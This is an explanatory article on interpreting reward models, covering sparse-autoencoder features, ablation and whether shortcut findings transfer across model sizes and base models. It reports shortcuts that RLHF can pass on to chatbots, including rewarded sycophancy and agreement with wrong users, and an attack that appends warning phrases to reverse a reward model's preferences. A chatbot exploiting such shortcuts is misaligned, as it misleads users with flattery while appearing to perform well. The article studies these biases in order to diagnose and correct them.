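# Do interpretability findings about reward models transfer across model size and base model?

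## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for a finding about one to transfer?

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score a response to a prompt with a single number, which stands in for human judgement. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. People are too slow to score every answer, so developers collect a large set of human comparisons between answers and train the reward model to predict them. Some researchers call reward models "preference models".

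Training a chatbot against a reward model can pass the reward model's mistakes on to the chatbot. If an unnecessary "thank you" raises the score, for example, training pushes the chatbot to add unnecessary thank-yous. Researchers therefore examine the internals of reward models to see what changes the score, and most of them use small open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Companies mostly train their chatbots against production reward models whose internals outsiders cannot examine. A finding's practical value therefore depends on whether it transfers, meaning that it also holds in a reward model other than the one in which it was found. "Transfer" can refer to several different claims, and distinguishing them requires some technical detail.

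### From comparisons to scores

A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into some 50,000 numbers, one for each word or word fragment it could write next. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the conversion plainly: take a model that has already gone through pretraining, remove that last layer, and put in one with a single output. The model at the start of this process is the base model. (Some newer reward models write out a judgement instead; the term here means the single-score kind.)

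The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one that a human preferred and one that the human rejected. Nobody supplies absolute marks. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies the link between comparisons and scores. It gives each response a strength of e^r, where r is its score, and sets the chance that A beats B to A's share of the total strength:

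P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The middle step divides top and bottom by e^(r_A). The result is an S-shaped function, usually written σ. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, while a deficit of 1 gives 27%.

Training then makes the recorded human choices as probable as it can. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one pair as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is averaged over the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) goes through the derivation. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to this score difference is one minus the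 predicted probability of the human's choice. It is 0.05 for the first pair, which barely affects the weights any more, and 0.73 for the second, which still affects them a lot.

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) set by the prompt x alone to all of those scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that this also preserves every ranking of responses to one prompt and every choice of the best out of several. A score of −7 is therefore not bad in itself, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar training comparisons, so a model trained to compare poems only with other poems has no firm basis for ranking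 a poem against a piece of code.

In practice, raw scores do hold some information across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models, subtracted from each response's score the mean score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. The human helpfulness ratings of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But the training loss doesn't guarantee that raw scores hold this information, so anyone comparing two reward models should compare score differences on the same prompts.

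### The reward direction

As a language model reads text, it holds at each position a long list of numbers, its activation, which every layer adds to. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama family the list has 4,096 entries. The scoring layer takes the activation h at the last token of the response and computes

r = w_r · h + b

where w_r is a fixed list of 4,096 weights, b is a constant, and the dot means: multiply entry by entry and add up. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, builds every one of its tools on this equation. Geometrically, the score measures how far h extends along one direction, the reward direction w_r. For two responses the constant drops out, leaving r_A − r_B = w_r · (h_A − h_B), and any part of the difference at right angles to w_r has no effect on the score at all.

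A reward model is in one respect easier to study than a chatbot. It has only one output to explain, a score, and the direction that determines the score can be read from its weights.

### Splitting a score into features

Individual entries of h mean little, because a model packs many more concepts into h than h has entries. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which an encoder turns h into a long list of feature activities, nearly all zero, and a decoder adds the corresponding directions back together. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus the total feature activity. A common variant, TopK, keeps the k largest activities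 and sets the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues used a dictionary 16 times as wide as the activation and set k to 3/64 of the activation's width. For an activation with 4,096 entries, that gives 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once.

A feature is a direction d_i that tends to be active for one recognisable property of the text, such as containing a web address. Researchers identify the property by reading the passages on which the feature is most active, or have another language model do so.

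Now put the two equations together. The SAE gives

h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + c

where f_i is the activity of feature i and c is a constant vector. Substitute this into r = w_r · h + b. The dot product distributes over a sum, so

r ≈ f_1 (w_r · d_1) + f_2 (w_r · d_2) + … + (w_r · c + b)

Each feature adds its activity times w_r · d_i to the score. We call w_r · d_i the feature's reward weight, and it is the number of points the score changes per unit of activity. It depends only on the weights of the two networks, so computing it doesn't require running the model.

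In an invented example with three features, a user asks how to reset a router. Response A gives full instructions and a link to the manual. Response B gives less detailed instructions and tells the user their guess was good. The constant term is −1.2.

| Feature | Reward weight | Activity in A | Contribution to A | Activity in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic instructions | +0.8 | 3.0 | +2.4 | 2.0 | +1.6 |
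| Web link | −0.6 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the user | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Constant | | | −1.2 | | −1.2 |
| Score | | | 0.0 | | 0.9 |

B leads by 0.9, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 71% chance that a human would prefer it. Without the link's contribution, A would score 1.2, lead by 0.3 and have a 57% chance of being preferred, so the penalty on links decided the comparison. Links and agreement are both shortcut features in this example because they predict which response people picked in the training data but aren't what people value in an answer.

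The "≈" can be a poor approximation, because whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct still goes through w_r. Standard SAE training minimises error in all directions alike, so a small overall error can still produce a large error in the score. The split also holds only for features read off just before the scoring layer. Later layers can amplify, cancel or transform a feature from the middle of the network, and w_r · d_i covers only the part that reaches the scoring layer unchanged. Unfortunately, Riggs and Brinkmann found that their SAEs were worst in the late layers, both in reconstruction and in how well a human could interpret the features.

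Zhang and colleagues avoid the approximation by building a different model. They cut a Llama-3 model in half, attach an already trained SAE encoder at the cut, and put the scoring layer directly on the feature activities, so the score is exactly a weighted sum of those activities. For instance, one feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.0008. However, the split is exact only for the reward model they designed, and it remains approximate for an ordinary one.

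### Three ways to test a feature

Splitting a score leaves the model untouched and is a form of attribution. A causal test intervenes.

Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its activity to zero, while the rest of the model still runs. Riggs and Brinkmann ablated a feature for "I don't know" in a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the score of one response rose from 4.79 to 6.02. Against a hypothetical rival response scoring 5.00, that would raise its chance of being preferred from 45% to 73%.

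Activation patching runs the model on two responses, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the score. Copying an activation from the rejected response's run into the preferred response's run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the high score, and the reverse swap tests whether the preferred response's activation is sufficient to produce one. Preference data suit this method, as Nadaf remarks, because they come in pairs.

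Attribution patching estimates the same effect by multiplying the gradient of the score with respect to an activation by the size of the proposed change. It covers every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it treats the model as if it were linear. Riggs and Brinkmann used it to narrow 32,000 features to 300 candidates, then ablated those one at a time. They estimated that this took about a hundredth of the work of ablating all 32,000.

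### Four senses of transfer

Suppose somebody finds that a small reward model gives lower scores to answers with links, and traces this to one of the model's features. At least four things could be true of a second reward model.

The weakest form of transfer is that the second model shows the same bias in its behaviour. This can be tested without access to the model's internals, using minimal pairs, which are responses that differ only in the property in question. On two such pairs from Nadaf's library, the open reward models Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B both gave much lower scores to sycophantic answers, though two pairs provide only a hint. A shared bias can still have different causes. Riggs and Brinkmann found that the link penalty in their model came from a cluster of features, including one active on "://" after "https" and another on the slash after ".com". A second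 model could penalise links through a feature that responds to any text crowded with slashes. It would show the same bias in every test with links, but it would lack the original features and would also penalise file paths, which those tests would miss.

A stronger claim is that the same feature exists in both models, meaning that the second model also has a direction active on the same kind of text. This may be easier to meet than it sounds. Riggs and Brinkmann suspect, though they call the idea unsubstantiated, that a reward model learns few features from scratch and mostly reuses those of its base model. If they are right, common features will appear in nearly all reward models, and their presence will be weak evidence of how they affect the score. Nadaf extracted a direction for verbosity from both of his models, but adding one unit of it raised the Skywork score by 0.91 and lowered the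 ArmoRM score by 0.003.

The third sense requires the same sign and a comparable reward weight. Comparing weights needs a common unit, because score scales differ greatly between reward models. On pairs that test verbosity, the average gap between the preferred and the rejected response is 5.2 points in Skywork and 0.05 in ArmoRM. Nadaf's verbosity effects are roughly +18% of that gap in Skywork and −6% in ArmoRM, so the ArmoRM effect is almost 300 times smaller in raw points but about a third of the size as a share of the gap. Agreement in sign alone is not enough. If the link feature in the router example had a weight of −0.06 instead of −0.6, response A would beat response B by 0.18 with the link still in it.

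Last, the feature may play the same causal role, meaning that ablating or patching it changes the score in the same direction and by a similar share in both models. Two models could each have a link feature with a comparable weight and still differ here if, in one of them, several other features respond to the same link and keep the score down after the first is ablated. Riggs and Brinkmann saw this in a single model. After they ablated the top five link features, an answer with a made-up link still scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Such a feature would have passed an attribution test, and attribution and causal tests often disagree in reward models.

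These senses of transfer are only roughly ordered. In Nadaf's minimal pairs, confident wording lowered the score in Skywork and raised it in ArmoRM, but the direction he extracted for confidence raised the score in both. The pairs are more likely to be the source of the mismatch, since each probe had only two, but the example shows why anyone claiming transfer should name the test they used.

The same problem exists for language models in general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism and proposes five kinds of correspondence: function, position within the network, the point in training at which the mechanism develops, relations to other components, and geometry. He then compared attention heads that look back to the previous token across small models that differed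 only in their random starting point. These heads emerged at about the same point in training in every run, but their position in the network varied considerably more. Similarly, Barez and colleagues see decent support for the idea that different models arrive at the same algorithm, but less for the idea that they arrive at the same internal representation. For a reward model, a mechanism's effect on the score matters more than its location, which is why two of the four senses above concern weight and effect.

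The relevant sense of transfer depends on what someone wants to do. A developer who worries that a chatbot will learn to avoid links only needs to know whether the behaviour transfers. But if the plan is to repair a reward model by deleting a feature found in a different one, the developer needs to know whether the feature's causal role transfers.

### Why small models, and what differs between two of them

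One reason is computing time. Nadaf reports that, on a single high-end GPU, training an SAE for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 8 to 24 hours, and patching all 64 of the model's main components for one pair of responses takes about half an hour. At that rate, 200 pairs would take more than four days, and he patched one pair per category. Ready-made SAEs are only a partial solution. Barez and colleagues list the Gemma Scope releases as the main open resource above 10 billion parameters, but Google trained those on its Gemma language models, not on reward models derived from them. The other reason is that all of these methods need the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use them on a reward model that a company keeps private.

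A reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's post questioned whether its findings would generalize, asking if the reward model behind ChatGPT would also contain such crude features. One of the two researchers replied that this would be very surprising, and described the post's model as "pretty bad". It was built on the old GPT-J and trained on inconsistent data.

That reply mentions the base model and the data together, and in most comparisons their effects are hard to separate. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. For reward models, the equivalents are size, base model, and training data or recipe, and these usually all differ between any two published reward models. The GPT-J model and Skywork differ in at least base model and data. Skywork and ArmoRM are the same size and come from neighbouring Llama versions, so size cannot explain why one lowers the score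 for confident wording and the other raises it. But their training differs in several ways. Skywork learned a single score from pairwise preferences, while ArmoRM learned 19 separate ratings and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

Separating the causes requires models trained for that purpose. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models from Qwen3 at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in three versions that differed only in the loss, with the same base model, data, optimiser, number of updates and random seeds. They also retrained a single configuration several times, keeping size, base model and recipe fixed, and the resulting models still disagreed on the order of 15 to 19% of same-prompt pairs.

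## Which shortcut features have been found in small reward models?

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for traces of the reward inside RLHF-trained language models before anyone applied them to a reward model. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained two very small language models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, by rewarding them for using words that people had rated as positive. They then trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each layer, kept the features that appeared in both, and had GPT-4 describe them. In a Pythia-70m trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions about films, compared with 13 of 50 in the base model. The researchers doubted that a base model really has so many features for film reviews. All their sample texts were film reviews, which probably skewed GPT-4's descriptions.

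In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained probes, small models that predict the reward from the features of the language model under training. The rewards for individual words came from a fixed table, so there was no reward model to examine. For these words, the rank correlation between predicted and true reward was 0.09 in Pythia-160m and lower in the two other models tested. Ablating the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m but left it unchanged at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m.

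### The 2024 study

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied sparse autoencoders to an actual reward model. The model has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on HH, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset of some 160,000 response pairs, each labeled with the response a human preferred.

Brinkmann trained SAEs on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, with 32,000 features per layer, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH dialogue. The two researchers then scored the HH responses and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap between the preferred and the rejected response. On these they ran attribution patching and then ablated the 300 most promising features. The patching used integrated gradients, a refinement that takes the gradient at several points (here four) between the feature's actual activity and zero, because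 a single gradient can mislead when the score doesn't change linearly. They also wrote short test prompts by hand for the features that looked interesting.

This procedure finds strong features but would usually miss a feature that shifts thousands of scores slightly, because it would rarely show up among the 2,000 widest gaps. The post also concentrates on the odd features. Many others looked sensible, such as features for staying on topic and for correct grammar, so the list below can't be used to estimate what share of the score comes from shortcuts.

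| Text in the response | Effect on the score | Features ablated together | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | 1 | One response rises from 4.79 to 6.02; in test prompts a gap remains |
| Repetition of earlier text | Lowers it | 2 | Most of the gap closes |
| Web links | Lowers it | 5 | A made-up link still scores below an irrelevant fact |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | 4 | The bonus disappears for one wording of the answer but not for another |
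| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Raises it | 3 | The bonus shrinks but remains |

The "I don't know" feature is in layer 12. Its activity is around 50 on the word "know" after "I don't", and around 15 on some other words, including "say". Ablating it had no effect on the rejected response in the example pair, where the feature was inactive. In a handwritten test, the intended answer, "I don't know", scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France." and a "yo mama" joke. Ablation raised the score of every response in which the feature was active, but not by enough to explain the whole difference. Punctuation was one confounder, because the same words scored better with it.

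Ablating a single repetition feature removed only part of the gap, so Riggs and Brinkmann searched again and found a second feature, active on punctuation that follows repeated text. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within 0.016 of zero, so 0.14 is about nine times the usual spread. They then tested both features on five questions with four phrasings each. Ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated control answers.

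The "No problem!" feature is active only if "Thank you" comes first. Wrapping the correct answer "France's capital is Paris." in "Thank you. No problem!" gave it a higher score than the answer alone. Four features contributed: one for "Thank you", two for parts of "No problem" and one for the punctuation after "Thank you". In the study's closest result to sycophancy, telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong also raised the score. Riggs and Brinkmann found the same effect with questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

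These test prompts were all under 100 tokens and had few conversational turns, and Riggs and Brinkmann warn that the effects might not hold in longer conversations.

### What ablation failed to explain

In nearly every case, ablating the features moved the score in the expected direction, but by less than the full difference. The post lists among its main findings that the features still did not explain all of the score differences after a couple of hours of trying.

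Some of the shortfall probably comes from feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one property over several dictionary entries. The link features had clearly similar directions, and Riggs thought that an ideal SAE would have merged them. He could not write prompts that used the features for film titles and famous people's names to change the score as he expected, although these features had appeared important under attribution and ablation. He later suspected that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list, but did not test this.

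The late layers were also a problem. At layer 20, the SAE's reconstruction pointed in nearly the same direction as the original activation but left a very large share of the variance unexplained, which Riggs found weird. One possible cause is a large component that is the same for every text. An SAE that reproduces this component gets the overall direction almost right even if it misses most of what differs between two responses, and only those differences matter when comparing their scores. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that activations this late in a reward model may not be sums of a few features, in which case a bigger SAE wouldn't help much.

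*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives some independent evidence that a phrase can act through many features at once. It covers four reward models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including two recent Skywork models, with SAEs trained on HH. The attack appends a caution to the better response ("Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading") and a reassurance to the worse one. The paper keeps only the pairs in which this reverses the model's preference. It's debatable whether the caution leaves the response as good as before, since a wrong warning is a flaw. On the HH pairs, suppressing the features most activated by the added phrases restored the original preference in 25 to 61% of cases, depending on the model. A learned correction that could draw on every feature restored it in 81 to 100%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the correction was trained on reversed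 pairs, but the gap fits what Riggs and Brinkmann saw with links. Suppression also cut the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy on a general test of reward models from 83% to 58%.

### Would reading the scored examples have worked as well?

One commenter on the 2024 post doubted that the SAEs were worth the effort. The commenter argued that someone could instead read high-scoring responses, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", and test whether lengthening an answer or adding a "thank you" raises its score. As far as the commenter knew, developers already do this and have found strong shortcuts such as length.

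Riggs replied that features help in two ways. A researcher can form hypotheses by taking a response whose score looks undeservedly high and listing the features that distinguish it from a baseline response. Features also help reveal accidental changes. Someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also delete the final full stop, and punctuation affects this model's score. Checking the features would at least show the experimenter that both had changed. Riggs conceded that his method was poor at finding shortcuts across a large dataset without an initial hypothesis, and he added the failed features to the post's summary at the commenter's prompting.

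The post doesn't directly compare SAEs with the plain method, which has since become more systematic. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated version that proposes explanations for 50 response pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, filters them with counterfactual edits, and arrives at six candidate shortcuts. Fine-tuning on data built from such candidates made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues. Finding shortcuts with SAEs therefore doesn't prove that SAEs were necessary. The case for them rests on Riggs's point about isolating effects, and incomplete ablation weakens it. If five link features account for only part of the link penalty, an experimenter who tracks only those five will miss some of what an edit changes.

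The plain method also suits tests of transfer because, like any test with minimal pairs, it needs only scores.

### The base model was probably Pythia, not GPT-J

Riggs blamed some of the crudeness on the base model, which the post describes as GPT-J with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-J has about 6 billion, so the figure better fits Pythia-6.9B, also from EleutherAI.

Files on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, support the view that the post's reward model was built on Pythia rather than GPT-J. The reward model that matches the post's description is usvsnsp's *pythia-6.9b-rm-full-hh-rlhf*. Its model card links to an EleutherAI training run but doesn't give accuracy or settings. The model has the GPT-NeoX architecture, which Pythia uses and GPT-J does not. Its weights take up 26.6 gigabytes, or 6.65 billion parameters at four bytes each. This matches Pythia-6.9B, which has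 6.86 billion parameters, after removing the roughly 0.21 billion in its output layer to make room for a single score. The Elriggs account, apparently Riggs's own, also stores earlier SAEs in *pythia-6.9-rm*, and their file names contain the name of this reward model.

The correction hardly affects the argument about weakness, since both are old models of similar size, but it matters more to anyone who wants to repeat the study. EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* belongs to a family of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Training each model into a reward model on HH would show how the shortcuts change with size while the pretraining data stay fixed.

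### Why are the features so crude?

The commenter gwern objected that penalising links just for being links makes little sense, because language models have memorised many useful URLs. He asked whether the SAE was breaking a subtler computation into simple pieces, or whether preference learning "is really just that dumb". How much of the study should carry over to other models depends on the answer. The reward model may be better than it looks if the SAE is oversimplifying its computation, but a much larger model could learn the same penalty if it comes from the training data.

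Besides the inconsistent data, Riggs blamed the reward model itself, which separated preferred from rejected responses poorly and was too small to have very complex features.

He gave figures for the poor separation. The model had trained on all but the first 20,000 of 156,000 pairs. Preferred responses led by 1.04 points on average over the whole set, and by 1.36 points over the 136,000 pairs used in training. Taken at face value, these averages imply that on the 20,000 unseen pairs the preferred response trailed by about 1.1 points:

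(156 × 1.04 − 136 × 1.36) / 20 ≈ −1.1

That would be worse than guessing, and hard to explain by weak training alone. The first 20,000 pairs may reward different behaviour from the rest, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the model is weak evidence for claims about reward models in general.

The commenter nostalgebraist suggested that a reward model might score responses like those in HH sensibly and go wrong only on strange text, such as the test prompts. Riggs agreed that this was the likely explanation for "Thank you. No problem!". As far as he knew, though he hadn't checked, no assistant response in HH thanks the user and then answers its own thanks. Assistants say "My pleasure" after the user says "thank you". The training data therefore wouldn't show how to score the odd phrase. The error could still do harm, because RLHF searches for high-scoring text and may produce text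 unlike the training data. Another commenter concluded that the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour during RLHF.

nostalgebraist also proposed a way to separate some of these explanations: look at training pairs in which a shortcut points to the wrong answer, such as those where the human preferred the response with the link. If the reward model confidently gets them wrong, it has learned only the crude rule. If it gets them right while the link feature is active, other features must be outweighing the penalty. If it gets them right and the link feature is inactive, the feature depends on more than the presence of a link, and its label is too simple. The SAE could also have missed the relevant features, though nostalgebraist thought this unlikely. The thread contains no results from such a test. It would be cheap, and running the same pairs through a second reward model would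 be a better check of transfer than handwritten prompts about Paris.

### How far the training data explain the shortcuts

nostalgebraist did count strings in the HH training set. The string "https://" occurs only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. For "I don't know" the counts are 165 and 230. These numbers are enough to work out what a reward model would learn if it knew nothing else about the responses.

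Suppose its only feature has activity 1 when a response contains a link and 0 otherwise, with reward weight w. In each of the 1,139 pairs with a link on one side, the response with the link leads by w points, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a chance σ(w) of being the preferred one. The training loss over these pairs is

L(w) = −199 ln σ(w) − 940 ln σ(−w)

and its slope is 1,139 σ(w) − 199. The slope is zero when σ(w) = 199/1,139, or 17%, which gives

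w = ln(199/940) ≈ −1.55

This model does best by subtracting about 1.55 points from every response with a link. It then always picks the response without the link, which is wrong for 199 pairs (17%). A penalty on links can therefore arise without any flaw in training or in the SAE.

For "I don't know", the same steps give w = ln(165/230) ≈ −0.33 and an error rate of 42%, not much better than chance. The incentive to learn the rule is also far weaker, because moving from a weight of zero to the best weight reduces the total loss by about 5, compared with about 262 for links.

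The counts explain the link penalty well but only part of the "I don't know" penalty. Ablating the "I don't know" feature raised one score by 1.23 points, almost four times the increase predicted from the counts. Some of the difference is due to selection, because Riggs looked first at the responses that each feature affected most. The feature may also respond to more than the phrase, since it is active on "say".

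A study of the preference data also supports the broader reading. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the differences between paired responses in seven preference datasets, without looking inside any reward model. In HH, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers a response's win rate by 14 percentage points after adjusting for length, and this difference appears in 23% of the pairs. Giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raises the win rate by 7 points. nostalgebraist's counts show a similar drop for the exact phrase "I don't know". A response wins 42% of the time when only it contains the phrase and 58% when only its rival does, a difference of 16 points. Only about 400 pairs have the phrase in just one response, but the wider preference for direct answers appears throughout the dataset, and a reward model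 could easily learn from it to penalize "I don't know".

Neither kind of count shows why people chose as they did. Many of the links may have been made up or given in place of an answer. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the human's choice.

Movva and colleagues' results also bear on whether small reward models learn shortcuts because of limited capacity. On subjective conversations, reward models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters predicted human choices about equally well. A simple formula based on a dictionary of 32 features, with an average of four active per pair of responses, achieved about two-thirds of the 3-billion-parameter model's improvement over guessing. Much of what a reward model can learn from such data is therefore coarse. The results could differ for questions with objectively correct answers, which the researchers had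 filtered out.

A larger reward model trained on HH should learn the same link penalty of about 1.55 points if it has no better clue than the presence of a link, because the formula for w does not depend on model size. Extra capacity can help only with the exceptions, and only if something in the text distinguishes them.

Suppose a larger model can tell made-up links from real ones. In this example, the response with a made-up link wins 60 of 900 pairs and the response with a real link wins 139 of 239. These splits are invented, but their totals match nostalgebraist's counts. The best weights are then ln(60/840) ≈ −2.64 for made-up links and ln(139/100) ≈ +0.33 for real ones, and the error rate falls from 17% to 14%. Someone who tested this model with made-up links, as Riggs and Brinkmann did, would measure a larger penalty than in the smaller model. They might conclude that the shortcut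 had grown worse with size, even though the larger model penalises only the made-up links. A test of transfer therefore needs both kinds of link.

A larger model has more room to improve on "I don't know", because 42% of the pairs go against the rule of penalising it. The model might learn when admitting ignorance is the right answer, and its average penalty for the bare phrase could be small from the start. The score of "Thank you. No problem!" can't be predicted from the HH data, because the phrase never occurs in training. Its score depends on how the model generalises, which the base model may affect more than anything in HH.

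Shortcuts may not carry over to a reward model trained on other data, because the preferences change. Movva and colleagues found that HH annotators favour deflecting unethical requests, while the strongest preference among users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, is against refusals. Reddit users, unlike HH annotators, like jokes. A model that was never trained on HH might well lack the link penalty, but better data have not removed shortcuts altogether. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

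## Do larger and newer reward models still rely on shortcuts?

Fein and colleagues ran the same tests on five reward models of different ages and sizes. The oldest is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. Three are from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training pipeline but start from different base models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, from the research institute AllenAI, also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, accuracy is 89.4% for the Skywork Llama model and 26.4% for the DeBERTa model.

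The table gives their main results. The figures for answer position are averages over four sets of questions.

| | DeBERTa | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | AllenAI Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct answer when it is concise | 49.5% | 79.3% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| Picks the correct answer when it is verbose | 83.7% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 56.2% |
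| Accuracy lost to a hedge on the correct answer (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Agrees with a user who is wrong | 63.3% | 43.1% | 23.7% | 30.8% | 58.3% |
| Spread of accuracy across answer positions (points) | 22.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Average correlation with a language model's style | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

### The length bias has reversed

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model should pick the original and the lengthened correct solutions over the incorrect one equally often.

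The DeBERTa model performs at chance when the solutions are concise, but picks the correct one 84% of the time when that solution is verbose. Its mathematical ability can't have improved, so it is rewarding length. The four newer models' accuracy instead falls by between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

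The AllenAI model scores the padded correct solution above a wrong one only 56% of the time, which is hard to defend. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since 477 words is too long for a school maths problem and a rewrite can introduce mistakes.

The reversal also depends on what makes an answer longer. In another experiment, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday instructions. Among answers to the same instruction, longer ones still scored slightly higher in all three Skywork models (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13) and slightly lower in the AllenAI model (−0.06). The Skywork models therefore penalise padding in a maths solution but mildly favour longer answers to everyday instructions. A "length feature" found in one of them could track either padding or length in general, and researchers should check which before looking for it in a second model.

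### Hedging, agreement, answer order and style

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers from four question sets covering common sense, maths and general knowledge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell the least, but only because it was already close to chance.

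The penalty also applies to wrong answers, where a hedge ought to help. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7% of the maths questions. There are exceptions, such as one common-sense set where the AllenAI model favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. Still, Riggs and Brinkmann found the same kind of bias, a penalty for "I don't know", in their much weaker model, and it persists in models with new base models and training data.

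The sycophancy test adds the user's own guess to the question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the reward model ranks correctly without the guess, so agreeing with a wrong guess means switching away from the right answer. The best model agrees with wrong guesses 24% of the time. The AllenAI model mostly follows the user, agreeing with wrong guesses 58% of the time, nearly as often as the old DeBERTa model, and with correct guesses 99.6% of the time.

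The bias from answer order also reverses. The DeBERTa model favours the last option in a list, while the four newer models favour the first over the last. The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. When the options appear in running text, moving the correct option from first to last changes the Skywork Llama model's accuracy by 24 points on maths questions but has no effect on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

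For style, the researchers correlated the reward for each of 4,800 responses with how predictable the response was to one language model compared with the median of nine others. The average correlations are weak, explaining about 1% of the variation in ranks, but all five reward models tend to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of Llama-2-7B tends to get higher scores from the DeBERTa model (0.16) and lower scores from the Skywork Llama model (−0.21). These correlations are the study's weakest evidence of a shortcut, because text typical of a good chatbot may just be better text.

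### Removing a bias with a probe

Since curated data overshot on length, Fein and colleagues tried correcting the finished reward models instead. They collect two groups of responses that differ in one property, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same problems. They run the reward model on both groups and record the activation h at the last token, just before the scoring layer. They average h within each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This difference of means is the probe, p. For every new response, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

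h′ = h − (p · h) p

In a model that scores with w_r · h + b, the new score is

r′ = r − (p · h)(w_r · p)

The second bracket is the reward weight of the probe direction. If verbosity has a reward weight of −0.5 and a padded solution extends 4 units along p, the correction adds 2 points back to that solution's reward.

Because p points from one group's average to the other's, removing it makes the two averages identical, so the average score gap between the groups becomes exactly zero. This happens for any property on the examples used to build the probe, so a zero gap on those examples is not evidence of a good repair. To judge the repair, we need to check whether the reward model makes better choices on new responses and keeps the useful information it had.

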